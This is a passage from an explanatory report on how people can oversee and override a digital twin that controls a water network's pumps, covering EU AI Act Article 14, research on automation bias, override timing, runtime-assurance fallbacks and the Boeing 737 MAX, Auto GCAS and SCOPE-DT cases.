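An indemnity therefore protects a company only to the extent that whoever gives it can pay, and a company buying from a small software firm should ask for proof of the firm's insurance. The company should also read the exclusions in its own policy, since insurers commonly refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI. If the twin uses a language model, the company and its insurer could disagree about whether the model or the hydraulic solver caused the outage, and the decision record would be the main evidence.

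A contract between the company and the supplier can't take away the rights of people who never signed it. The EU directive also bars a manufacturer from limiting its liability to an injured person by contract. It does allow a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product to agree not to recover its losses from that firm, but the victim can still claim in full from the manufacturer. In England, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, even towards its own customers.

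The water company also keeps its regulatory duties. It can pay its supplier to store the logs and train the operators, but it remains the deployer under the AI Act. Insurance or an indemnity can't protect an employee from criminal prosecution either, as the Tempe case showed.

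## What does effective human oversight require?

To oversee a digital twin effectively, people need to understand it, check it against information from other sources, and have the time, authority and controls to act on their doubts. They also need to know that nobody will punish them for a reasonable doubt that turns out to be wrong. The EU AI Act requires suppliers and operating organisations to provide much of this, but its article on human oversight doesn't require anyone to measure how many mistakes the overseers catch. Experiments suggest that people miss many mistakes, especially when the software is usually right.

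### Approving, supervising and setting limits

People can approve each of a twin's actions before it happens, supervise the twin while it acts, or set limits in advance on what it may do. An engineer at the water company could program such a limit, for example "never stop a pump if a nearby pressure reading is more than five minutes old".

That rule would have prevented the outage without the operator's help, and software applies it as reliably at 02:10 as at noon. But limits cover only dangers that somebody foresaw, while an operator might learn of an unexpected one from a customer who calls because the taps are running dry.

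Approving every action takes time, even though the great majority are fine. Supervision takes less time, but the twin has already acted by the time the supervisor notices a mistake. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), usually recommends approval for high-risk systems, even when there are many actions to approve, because the harm from acting first may be hard to reverse. Lam and colleagues point out that too much manual intervention can slow the response and make the system less reliable. For example, if a burst main is flooding a street, waiting ten minutes for approval to operate a valve prolongs the flooding.

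A company can combine these methods, for example by letting the twin adjust pump speeds within fixed limits while an operator supervises, and requiring approval only for pump shutdowns that could leave a district short of water. Some control rooms let operators decide more themselves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, which offers power-grid operators several plans for preventing an overloaded line over the next 24 hours and leaves the decision to them.

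### Article 14 and the draft standard

The AI Act's rule on oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the supplier must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output
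- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the supplier can build human oversight measures into the product or specify them for the operating organisation to carry out. The article requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, so a water company may rely on one operator.

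The item on automation bias is weak, because a supplier could argue that a paragraph in the manual makes operators aware of it. Awareness may not help much. In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

European standards bodies are writing prEN 18229-3, a companion to the draft logging standard, to fill in the details. CEN says prEN 18229-3 applies to all sectors and is mainly for suppliers. Germany's public consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2026.

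CEN's draft sorts oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. It also covers several subjects that Article 14 leaves out. One clause covers testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it. Others deal with overloaded overseers, systems too fast for a person to intervene in real time, and how much risk may remain when a supplier leaves oversight measures to its customer.

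The draft also has a clause on the reaction timeframe, which matters for the pump. The pump stopped at 02:10:44 and the district fell below 20 psi at 02:16, so an operator had a little over five minutes to notice the mistake and prevent the harm. Suppose an alarm sounds at 22 psi, two minutes before the pressure reaches 20. If she needs one minute to find the cause and the pump needs another two to restore the pressure, she will always be too late. The company would have to raise the alarm threshold, make the pump restart automatically or check more carefully before stopping it.

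### What the operator needs

The water company could translate the law and the draft standard into six needs, each with a test:

| Need | In the control room | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The operator knows how the twin treats old readings | She predicts what it will do when a sensor freezes |
| Independent information | A pressure gauge that doesn't feed the twin | She finds a frozen reading without using the twin's output |
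| Time | Enough minutes to check each risky recommendation | Timings from busy shifts |
| Authority | She can reject a recommendation without permission | Rejections that a manager later reversed |
| Workable controls | Rejecting is as quick as approving | Timings for both on a simulator |
| No penalty for justified disagreement | Managers judge a rejection by what she could see | A review of appraisals and disciplinary cases |

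Article 14 and the operating organisation's duties under the Act cover competence, authority and controls fairly well, but neither covers how much time a person has for each decision or what happens to an employee who disagrees with the software.

Operators can easily overlook information from outside the twin because a control room may have a dozen screens that all display the same twin. If a faulty sensor feeds the map, the forecast and the trend chart, all three will agree and be wrong. Operators also have to be willing to believe the independent source. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's control room operators received several accurate telephone calls and discounted them.

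### Automation bias

Automation bias leads people to follow bad advice from software or miss problems that the software didn't flag. Parasuraman and Manzey found both errors in experts and novices. They also found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

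| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, and their 30% error rate is high for a product that a hospital would buy. The experiment therefore shows that expert reviewers can be misled on familiar work, but not how often this happens in a clinic or a control room.

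Other results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online participants, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker bias or none. A night operator whose neighbours could lose their water has more reason to pay attention than a paid online participant.

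Oversight also depends on how much effort it takes to correct the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. Record-keeping can therefore give operators an incentive to approve, if approving takes one click but rejecting requires a written explanation. The company could instead let operators reject with one click and dictate the reason within the next few minutes.

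People may trust digital twins too readily even before using them. *Trust me, I'm a twin?* (2025), a University of Bath study, examined attitudes in the car, aerospace and marine industries. Participants reported high trust in twins, including for uses that are not yet feasible. The study recommends that companies explain what a twin can do and how engineers developed and validated it.

However, the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, USAARL, considers it unclear how well the trust people report on a questionnaire matches their behaviour. It compared how much 17 military aviators said they trusted automation with how much they used it in simulated flight tasks, where the automation was 70% or 90% reliable. A similar comparison for a digital twin would show whether the enthusiasm that the Bath researchers found leads to careless approvals.

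### Loss of vigilance and loss of skill

An operator who supervises a reliable machine has little to do for most of a shift and then has to understand an unfamiliar problem quickly. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. According to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, these operators may struggle to find the source of a failure and choose the right response.

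Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated the loss of attention in 1993, using simulated flight tasks. Participants steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation had varying reliability. Operators may therefore become less attentive with a digital twin that behaves consistently than with an erratic one.

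People are also more likely to miss something they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, although the individual images were no harder to read.

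Some evidence comes from simulated control rooms. In experiments on a simulated formaldehyde plant, an AI adviser could improve operators' performance and reduce their mental workload. But as operators came to depend on its guidance, their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening in the plant, could decline. A company that measured only response times would see the improved performance without detecting this decline.

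Skills can also fade. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop.

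Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for operators of digital twins, but the remedy is easy enough to adopt without one. Once a month, an operator could plan a night's pumping by hand before seeing the twin's plan. This would keep the operator in practice, and large differences between the two plans would be worth investigating.

### What 1,000 reviews achieve

In an invented example, the water company's twin makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. At 60 a night, that takes about 17 nights. The operators catch 60% of the wrong recommendations, but they also reject 5% of the right ones:

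- errors caught: 20 × 0.60 = 12
- errors that pass: 20 − 12 = 8
- good recommendations rejected: 980 × 0.05 = 49

Review thus prevents 12 errors but causes 49 needless rejections. This is worthwhile if the average error does more than about four times as much damage as the average needless rejection (49 ÷ 12 ≈ 4.1). For pump stops it surely does, because wrongly stopping a pump can cut off a district, while running it for an extra hour wastes some electricity. But needlessly rejecting a recommendation to close a valve on a burst main could flood a street, so the same reviewer might do more harm than good in such cases.

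Only 12 of the 61 rejections, or about 20%, were correct, so a manager who checked them all might tell the operators to stop interfering. If the operators obeyed, the company would avoid the 49 mistakes but lose the 12 correct rejections. This is the best argument for protecting justified disagreement, since even a mistaken rejection can be part of a habit that prevents outages.

Operators also find it hard to learn from their rejections. If they approve a bad pump stop, they see the pressure drop, but if they reject a good one, the pump keeps running and nobody finds out that the pressure would have held. The company can give them some of this feedback by simulating the rejected stop the next day with corrected data.

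The figures of 60% and 5% won't stay constant. Suppose that on busy nights the operators approve almost everything, so that they catch 30% of the errors and reject 1% of the good recommendations. Suppose also that the supplier later improves the twin until only 2 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong:

| Situation | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that pass | Good recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
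| Careful review | 20 | 12 | 8 | 49 |
| Hurried review | 20 | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Better twin, careful review | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 50 |
| Better twin, hurried review | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 10 |

With the better twin, careful operators make about 42 needless rejections for every error they catch. They will notice that their doubts are nearly always mistaken and reasonably begin to doubt less. At the hurried rate, they catch about one error every 28 nights. The public is still safer, because 1.4 errors get through instead of 8, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the twin.

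Operators who have grown used to a better twin are a risk when conditions change. If a batch of sensors starts to fail and the error rate returns to 20 in 1,000, these operators will let 14 errors pass instead of the 8 they would once have missed. The company should therefore watch for signs that the twin is getting worse and warn the operators, instead of expecting them to notice from the recommendations alone.

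The effect of workload is uncertain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, notes that earlier studies have produced conflicting results on how time pressure affects automation bias. The effect may depend on the task. The company should compare its own operators' performance on quiet and busy nights before relying on a table like this one.

The example also treats all errors as equally easy to catch. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which reports two experiments on advice for steering ships, researchers made the advice wrong more often on harder problems because they expected real automation to behave that way. If a twin's errors are also concentrated in difficult cases, many of them will occur where reviewers are least able to catch them.

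### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

An explanation can help an operator judge a recommendation that looks strange. *Explainable Human-in-the-loop Dynamic Data-Driven Digital Twins* (Zhang, Bahsoon and colleagues, 2022) points out that a twin may choose an action that looks poor now because it leads to a better result later. Without an explanation, an operator can't tell such a choice from a fault. The paper also warns that explanations take time to understand and that people get annoyed if they have to confirm trivial decisions. It proposes a design but doesn't test it on operators.

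*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from other settings. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Showing the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference overall. This suggests that an operator adds little by repeating the twin's calculation, and more by using information the twin lacks, such as the fact that a technician is working on sensor 17.

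In the pump example, an explanation might even have done harm. "Demand is low and pressure at sensor 17 is steady at 45 psi" sounds convincing, but the claim about pressure was false. A list of the most influential readings, with the age of each, would be more useful, though less fluent.

Showing people how confident a system is helps them make better decisions if the stated confidence is accurate. In an experiment with 184 people solving logic puzzles, well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. A well-calibrated system that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Poorly calibrated scores improved accuracy by only 2% and made people more vulnerable to automation bias.

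The distinction also applies to the frozen sensor, though logic puzzles are very different from a water network. The twin calculated a 9% chance of low pressure as if the 20-minute-old reading were fresh, so the true risk was much higher. Showing "9%" would have been less misleading than showing a green "24 psi", but still misleading. Before displaying such figures, the company should check past forecasts to see whether pressure fell below the minimum in about 9% of the cases where the twin gave that probability, and make the twin widen its uncertainty as readings get older.

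### Seeded errors and second reviewers

A company can plant errors in a system's outputs to measure how many its operators catch. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode that produces wrong outputs, but only in test environments, because it could cause harm in live use.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied 24 people running a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Participants who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it might fail, though they still didn't check everything. This is good evidence that planted errors change behaviour, but weaker evidence that they improve decisions, because people who check more don't necessarily choose better.

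Measuring how often operators catch planted errors takes more errors than a company might expect. If operators catch 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, it narrows to between 50% and 70%. The planted errors should also resemble real ones. Absurd recommendations, such as stopping every pump in the city, would inflate the measured rate because they are easy to spot.

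The test can separate automation bias from lack of skill by asking for the operator's own judgement before showing the twin's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses this method with US military cadets and members of the public. Participants identify an aircraft, see a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and then keep or change their answer. If an operator correctly decides to keep the pump running but changes her mind when she sees the twin's advice, the problem is automation bias rather than her knowledge of hydraulics.

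Few tests last long enough to show how people use an algorithm once they are used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends experimental designs for studying people who use an algorithm repeatedly. For a control room, that would mean repeating the test after six months of night shifts.

Adding a second reviewer lets fewer errors through but can also lead to more good recommendations being rejected. If two operators each independently catch 60% of the errors and either can reject a recommendation, together they miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so about 3 errors get through instead of 8. They also turn down about 96 good recommendations.

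The calculation depends on the word "independently". In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation. The crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the automation hadn't flagged. Training that focused on automation bias didn't reduce the missed problems, but it did make people less likely to follow wrong advice, which suggests that Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training is a little too pessimistic.

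In the pump example, two people looking at the same green "24 psi" would probably both have approved it. The company would do better to add a second pressure sensor than a second operator. If it uses two people, one of them should see the raw readings and reach a conclusion before seeing the twin's output or hearing the colleague's view.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. Yet the policies give governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, on the grounds that a person will catch the errors. They also shift responsibility from the agencies and suppliers to the staff who use the software,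 making those staff moral crumple zones.

Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency would have to submit both for public review before adopting the system.

His examples include software that advises officials on people's lives, for instance in criminal courts, where nobody may find out for years whether a decision was right. A pump operator who approves a bad stop finds out in minutes, so oversight has a better chance of working in control rooms. But the rest of his argument applies there too. The water company's managers might well have accepted a twin with no check on stale readings because "the operator approves everything". If they had tested her with 100 frozen sensors while the screen showed green, she would have caught almost none,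 and nobody could have counted her approval as a safeguard.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised similar doubts for a different reason, the number and speed of automated actions. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in June 2026 about AI and financial stability, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do "is unlikely to be realistic", as reported in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

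Members of the Bank of England's advisory group on AI had already said that keeping a person in the loop might become harder as firms adopt more autonomous software (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank and the international Financial Stability Board thought keeping overall accountability was more important.

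These are objections to approving every action, not to human oversight as such. They are convincing for software that makes thousands of trades an hour, but less so for a water company that stops a few dozen pumps a night, particularly if it filters out the routine cases. An operator who reviewed only the ten riskiest recommendations could spend ten minutes on each and still have most of an eight-hour shift for other work.

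Accountability also can't replace intervention. An executive who knows they will have to explain an outage has a strong reason to prepare well, but someone still has to be able to restart a pump at 02:14. For a twin that adjusts hundreds of valves a minute, the regulators' point applies in full. The company has to rely on limits it sets and tests beforehand, and on people who can stop the whole system when those limits prove wrong.

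## How should a human override work?

A human override should let an operator reject, change or stop a digital twin's actions in time to prevent harm, and it should leave the physical system in a safe state. Where people can't act fast enough, the system also needs an automatic fallback. After an override, nobody should restore the twin's authority without evidence that the fault is gone.

### Five forms of override

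In the pump example, the operator could override the twin in five ways:

| Override | What the water network does next | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one recommendation | Pump 3 keeps running | The twin may have had a good reason, such as a burst main |
| Change it, for example by slowing the pump to 60% | Pressure falls, but by less | Nobody has simulated the new plan |
| Suspend one function, such as pump control | Pumps keep their settings while the twin still moves valves | The twin may close a valve that the pumps need open |
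| Return to manual control | Everything keeps its setting until the operator changes it | One person may not keep up with 200 valves |
| Emergency stop | The pumps lose power | The district loses its water |

Rejecting a recommendation is easy when nothing happens until somebody approves it, as with the approval gate in the Greek grid study. If the twin has already acted, rejecting the recommendation isn't enough, and the operator has to reverse the action. For example, pump 3 is already off at 02:11, so the operator has to turn it back on.

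A stop button can stop the twin or the equipment, with different results. If the operator halts the twin's software at 02:11, pump 3 stays off, because "stop" was the last command it received. If she cuts the power to the pumping station, the other pumps stop too, and the district runs out of water sooner.

A sudden stop can also damage the pipes. The change in pressure is roughly ρaΔv, where ρ is the density of water, a is the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and Δv is the change in the water's speed. If pressure waves travel at 1,000 metres per second, abruptly stopping water that moves at 1 metre per second changes the pressure by about 145 psi. Operators therefore normally slow a large pump gradually.

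The stop procedure that the EU AI Act requires must end in a safe state, but the safe state depends on the equipment. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that a ground vehicle can stop somewhere safe. An aeroplane has to keep flying, perhaps in a circle clear of obstacles, and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit. An insulin pump should stop if the patient's glucose is dangerously low, but a patient who makes no insulin can't go without it for long, so the usual fallback is a preset background dose.

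### The time test

An override prevents harm only if five steps together take less time than the harm does:

detection + understanding + decision + action + physical response < time to harm

Suppose the water company rounds its time to harm, a little over five minutes, down to 300 seconds and times its operators:

| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: an alarm sounds and the operator notices it | 90 | 90 |
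| Understanding: she connects it with pump 3 | 60 | 150 |
| Decision: she decides to restart the pump | 40 | 190 |
| Action: she sends the command | 10 | 200 |
| Physical response: the pump starts and pressure recovers | 120 | 320 |

The operator sent the command after 200 seconds, which was 20 seconds too late, although none of the steps looks unreasonably slow. The pressure takes 120 seconds to recover, so she had to send the command within 180 seconds. Automation bias could delay her further, because an operator who trusts the twin will look for the fault elsewhere.

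A better alarm might cut detection to 50 seconds and the average total to 280. But if the total varies from night to night in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, she will still be late about one time in four. The company should compare the limit with a slow response, such as the slowest 5%, which here would take about 329 seconds or more.

The nuclear industry has a standard for this problem, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019). It has requirements for deciding whether an operator may perform a safety action or an automatic system must, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. According to another GlobalSpec entry, the plant's design must provide at least the time intervals in the standard before anyone may count on an operator. By that approach, the water company could not count on its operator to save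 the district. It would have to restart the pump automatically or change the network so that pressure fell more slowly, for instance by adding a tank.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Optimistic assumptions about human response contributed to two air crashes. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which moved the tail stabiliser to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. Like the pump twin, MCAS acted on a bad reading, although it was not a digital twin. A high value from either of two sensors was enough to trigger it.

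According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing followed federal guidance when it assessed this danger and assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and correct it immediately. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the sensor fault also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, so the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first.

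Boeing had evidence that pilots might respond slowly to MCAS. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The House Transportation Committee (2020) noted that federal guidelines assume four seconds. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the test. It assumed a response time of four seconds or less, which helped put the failure in the less severe "major" category, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

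Aviation Week also reports that Boeing didn't rerun its safety assessments after giving MCAS more power over the stabiliser. In the NTSB's slightly different account, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after a change in March 2016, and the classification stayed the same. In either case, the tests left out the other alarms.

The pilots did have an override, a pair of switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, with the same faulty sensor, a different captain used the switches. He then turned the motor back on, and the problem returned almost at once. He switched the motor off again, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

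The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches too. This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser in its nose-down position, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to fly level. The switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric control of the stabiliser. The motor appears from the flight data to have been on again about 32 seconds before impact. Two brief nose-up commands followed, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down.

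This override stopped the software but did not undo what it had done, and it took away the pilots' quickest way to undo it. A button that halts the pump twin but leaves pump 3 off would have the same fault. A better button would halt the twin, restart pump 3, and leave the operator's own controls working.

Boeing's redesign also limited the software. An FAA official told Congress that MCAS would not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and could operate only once unless the problem had been "completely resolved" (Shepardson, 2019). In January 2020, Boeing recommended simulator training for all 737 MAX pilots, after years of marketing the aircraft as not needing it.

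### A trusted controller that takes over

Runtime assurance is the usual form of automatic fallback, and its best-known version is the Simplex architecture. A monitor watches the physical system while a complex main controller, such as a digital twin, runs it. If the system approaches a limit, the monitor switches control to a simpler backup that engineers have tested thoroughly. The main controller can also be a person.

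One advantage is that nobody has to prove the main controller safe. The company can keep the same monitor and backup when the supplier replaces model 4.2 with 4.3 or adds a language model. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance shouldn't replace some confidence in the main controller.

The monitor has to act before the system reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the crash. A car at distance d from the wall that can brake at a rate a is safe only if its speed v satisfies v² ≤ 2ad.

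The same reasoning gives the pressure at which pump 3 should restart. Suppose pressure in the district starts at 25 psi and falls by 1 psi a minute, the monitor needs half a minute to confirm a reading, the pump needs two minutes to restore pressure, and the sensor may be wrong by 0.5 psi:

restart pressure = 20 + 1 × (0.5 + 2) + 0.5 = 23 psi

The pressure reaches 23 psi after 120 seconds. The monitor restarts the pump at 150 seconds, and the pressure recovers by 270 seconds, within the 300-second limit. A restart set at 20 psi, like the one in the assurance case described earlier, would limit the harm but not prevent it.

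A cautious threshold also interrupts safe decisions. The twin forecast a lowest pressure of 24 psi with a standard deviation of 3. Even if that forecast is sound, the pressure has a 37% chance of falling below 23 psi and only a 9% chance of falling below 20, so about three quarters of the automatic restarts would be unnecessary. The monitor could do better by also checking how fast the pressure is falling, and restarting the pump only if the pressure would otherwise reach 20 psi before the pump could recover it. But such predictions depend on a model and become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

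Some good backup controllers are too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. In one case study, F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the controllers sometimes produced unsafe commands.

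A fallback that solves an immediate problem can also cause another one later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most work on runtime assurance focuses on immediate dangers, such as collisions, rather than on whether a vehicle can still complete its journey. If pump 3 draws from a small reservoir, restarting it every night could leave too little water for the morning peak, so somebody still has to plan for the hours after the fallback.

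### Independent stops and smooth handovers

A fallback that shares a fault with the twin is useless when that fault occurs. If the monitor reads sensor 17, it gets the same 45 psi reading as the twin and does nothing. The monitor needs its own sensor, and preferably its own power supply and network connection. FirstEnergy's backup server failed in 2003 after it took over the stalled software from the main server.

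The emergency stop also needs an independent circuit. If the button's signal goes through the twin, the button won't work when the twin freezes. Separate wiring to the pump's power supply works whatever the software is doing. The company should also put stop and restart controls at the pump, in case the control room loses its network.

Returning to manual control can abruptly change how equipment runs. If the twin is running a pump at 70% speed and the manual dial is at 20%, switching to manual suddenly slows the pump. Engineers prevent this by having the manual setting follow the twin's output until the moment of transfer, so that the pump stays at 70% until the operator moves the dial. The operator also needs a short list of what the twin was about to do, because a valve due to open at 02:20 won't open unless she opens it.

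A system near its limit may also switch repeatedly between the twin and the backup, which wears out equipment. Hobbs and colleagues describe a latched design that prevents this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person assessing the problem and returning control to the twin.

Instead of switching, software can blend the two controllers. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this on a modified F-16. In simplified form, the command sent to the aircraft is

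(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

where λ is 0 in normal flight and rises towards 1 as the aircraft nears a limit. On a water pump, if the twin asked for 40% speed and the backup for 100%, λ = 0.25 would give 55%. The F-16 stayed within its limits in all 14 test scenarios, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Blending wouldn't suit equipment that can only be on or off.

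### When the machine should prevail

The best-known example of a machine rightly taking control from a person also involves an F-16. In May 2016, a student pilot fainted during a turn of more than 8 g, and his jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it into a climb. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is safe.

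The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, also undated, puts the total at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The U.S. Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

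The designers of an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They knew that pilots would switch off a system that got in their way. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that pilots would not consider an activation a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up.

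Auto GCAS and MCAS both act without asking the pilot, so the details of their design matter more than whether the machine can take over. Auto GCAS does not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed. It makes one familiar manoeuvre and then stops. Pilots train with it, and they can interrupt it or turn it off. MCAS acted on a single faulty sensor and pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight. Most 737 MAX pilots didn't know it existed.

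A machine should act first when the harm would be severe, a person has no time to prevent it, and the machine's action is simple and does little damage if unnecessary. Restarting pump 3 normally meets this test, because an unnecessary restart wastes some electricity. It fails the test if a technician has her hands inside the pump, so she must be able to put a physical lock on the power switch that overrides the fallback, the twin and the control room.

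### Who may restore the twin's authority

Suspending a twin should be easier than restoring it. The night operator, acting alone, should be able to suspend pump control without first giving a reason, because a needless suspension does little harm. Operators should not restore control just because the screen looks normal again. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the captain switched the motor back on and the fault returned.

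The company could require two people to restore pump control. The data owner would confirm that sensor 17 works. The modeller would replay the 02:10 decision with the correct data and with the stale reading, to check that the twin now rejects the stale one. The twin could then return in stages, giving only advice for a few nights before it may propose pump stops again. The decision record should include both people's names and evidence.

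Roy (2026), in *SCOPE-DT*, proposes a way to automate part of this. For each action, his framework lists the data and services that the action depends on. Each dependency d has a value v of 1 if it is valid and 0 if not, and a group of them supports the action if

Σ v_d ≥ k

Suppose the twin may stop pump 3 only if at least two of three pressure sensors are valid, so k = 2. If sensor 17 freezes, the sum falls from 3 to 2, and the twin can still stop the pump. If another sensor fails, the sum falls to 1, and the twin can no longer stop pump 3, but it can still control pumps in other districts. This works only if the frozen sensor has been detected and marked invalid.

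Repairing the sensor isn't always enough to restore authority, because the incident may have interrupted an action halfway. Roy's framework attaches a list of obligations to each incident and keeps the action suspended until there is evidence that every obligation has been met. Applied to the water company, his list might look like this:

| What went wrong | What has to happen | Evidence needed |
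|---|---|---|
| A sensor froze | Somebody repairs it and takes new readings | Current readings that match a separate gauge |
| Somebody tampered with a sensor | The company finds a source it can trust | A check of the new source, and fresh readings from it |
| Too few sensors are valid | Somebody repairs one or approves an alternative | Records of at least two valid sensors |
| The twin closed a valve but never started the pump | The operator completes or reverses the sequence | Actual valve and pump positions |
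| Nobody knows whether a command arrived | The operator finds out before sending another | The pump controller's own record |

Roy evaluated the framework in 288 simulated runs, covering eight kinds of incident in manufacturing energy management, bank payments and insurance claims. He compared it with other methods, including full policy re-evaluation, which rechecks every action against its rules after an incident. The first two columns of results are for manufacturing, and the last is the average for all three fields:

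| Method | Unsafe actions carried out, as a share of proposals | Safe, unaffected actions completed | Authority restored too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Isolate only the failed area | 10.84% | 95.13% | 10.64% |
| Full policy re-evaluation | 0.67% | 97.17% | 5.22% |
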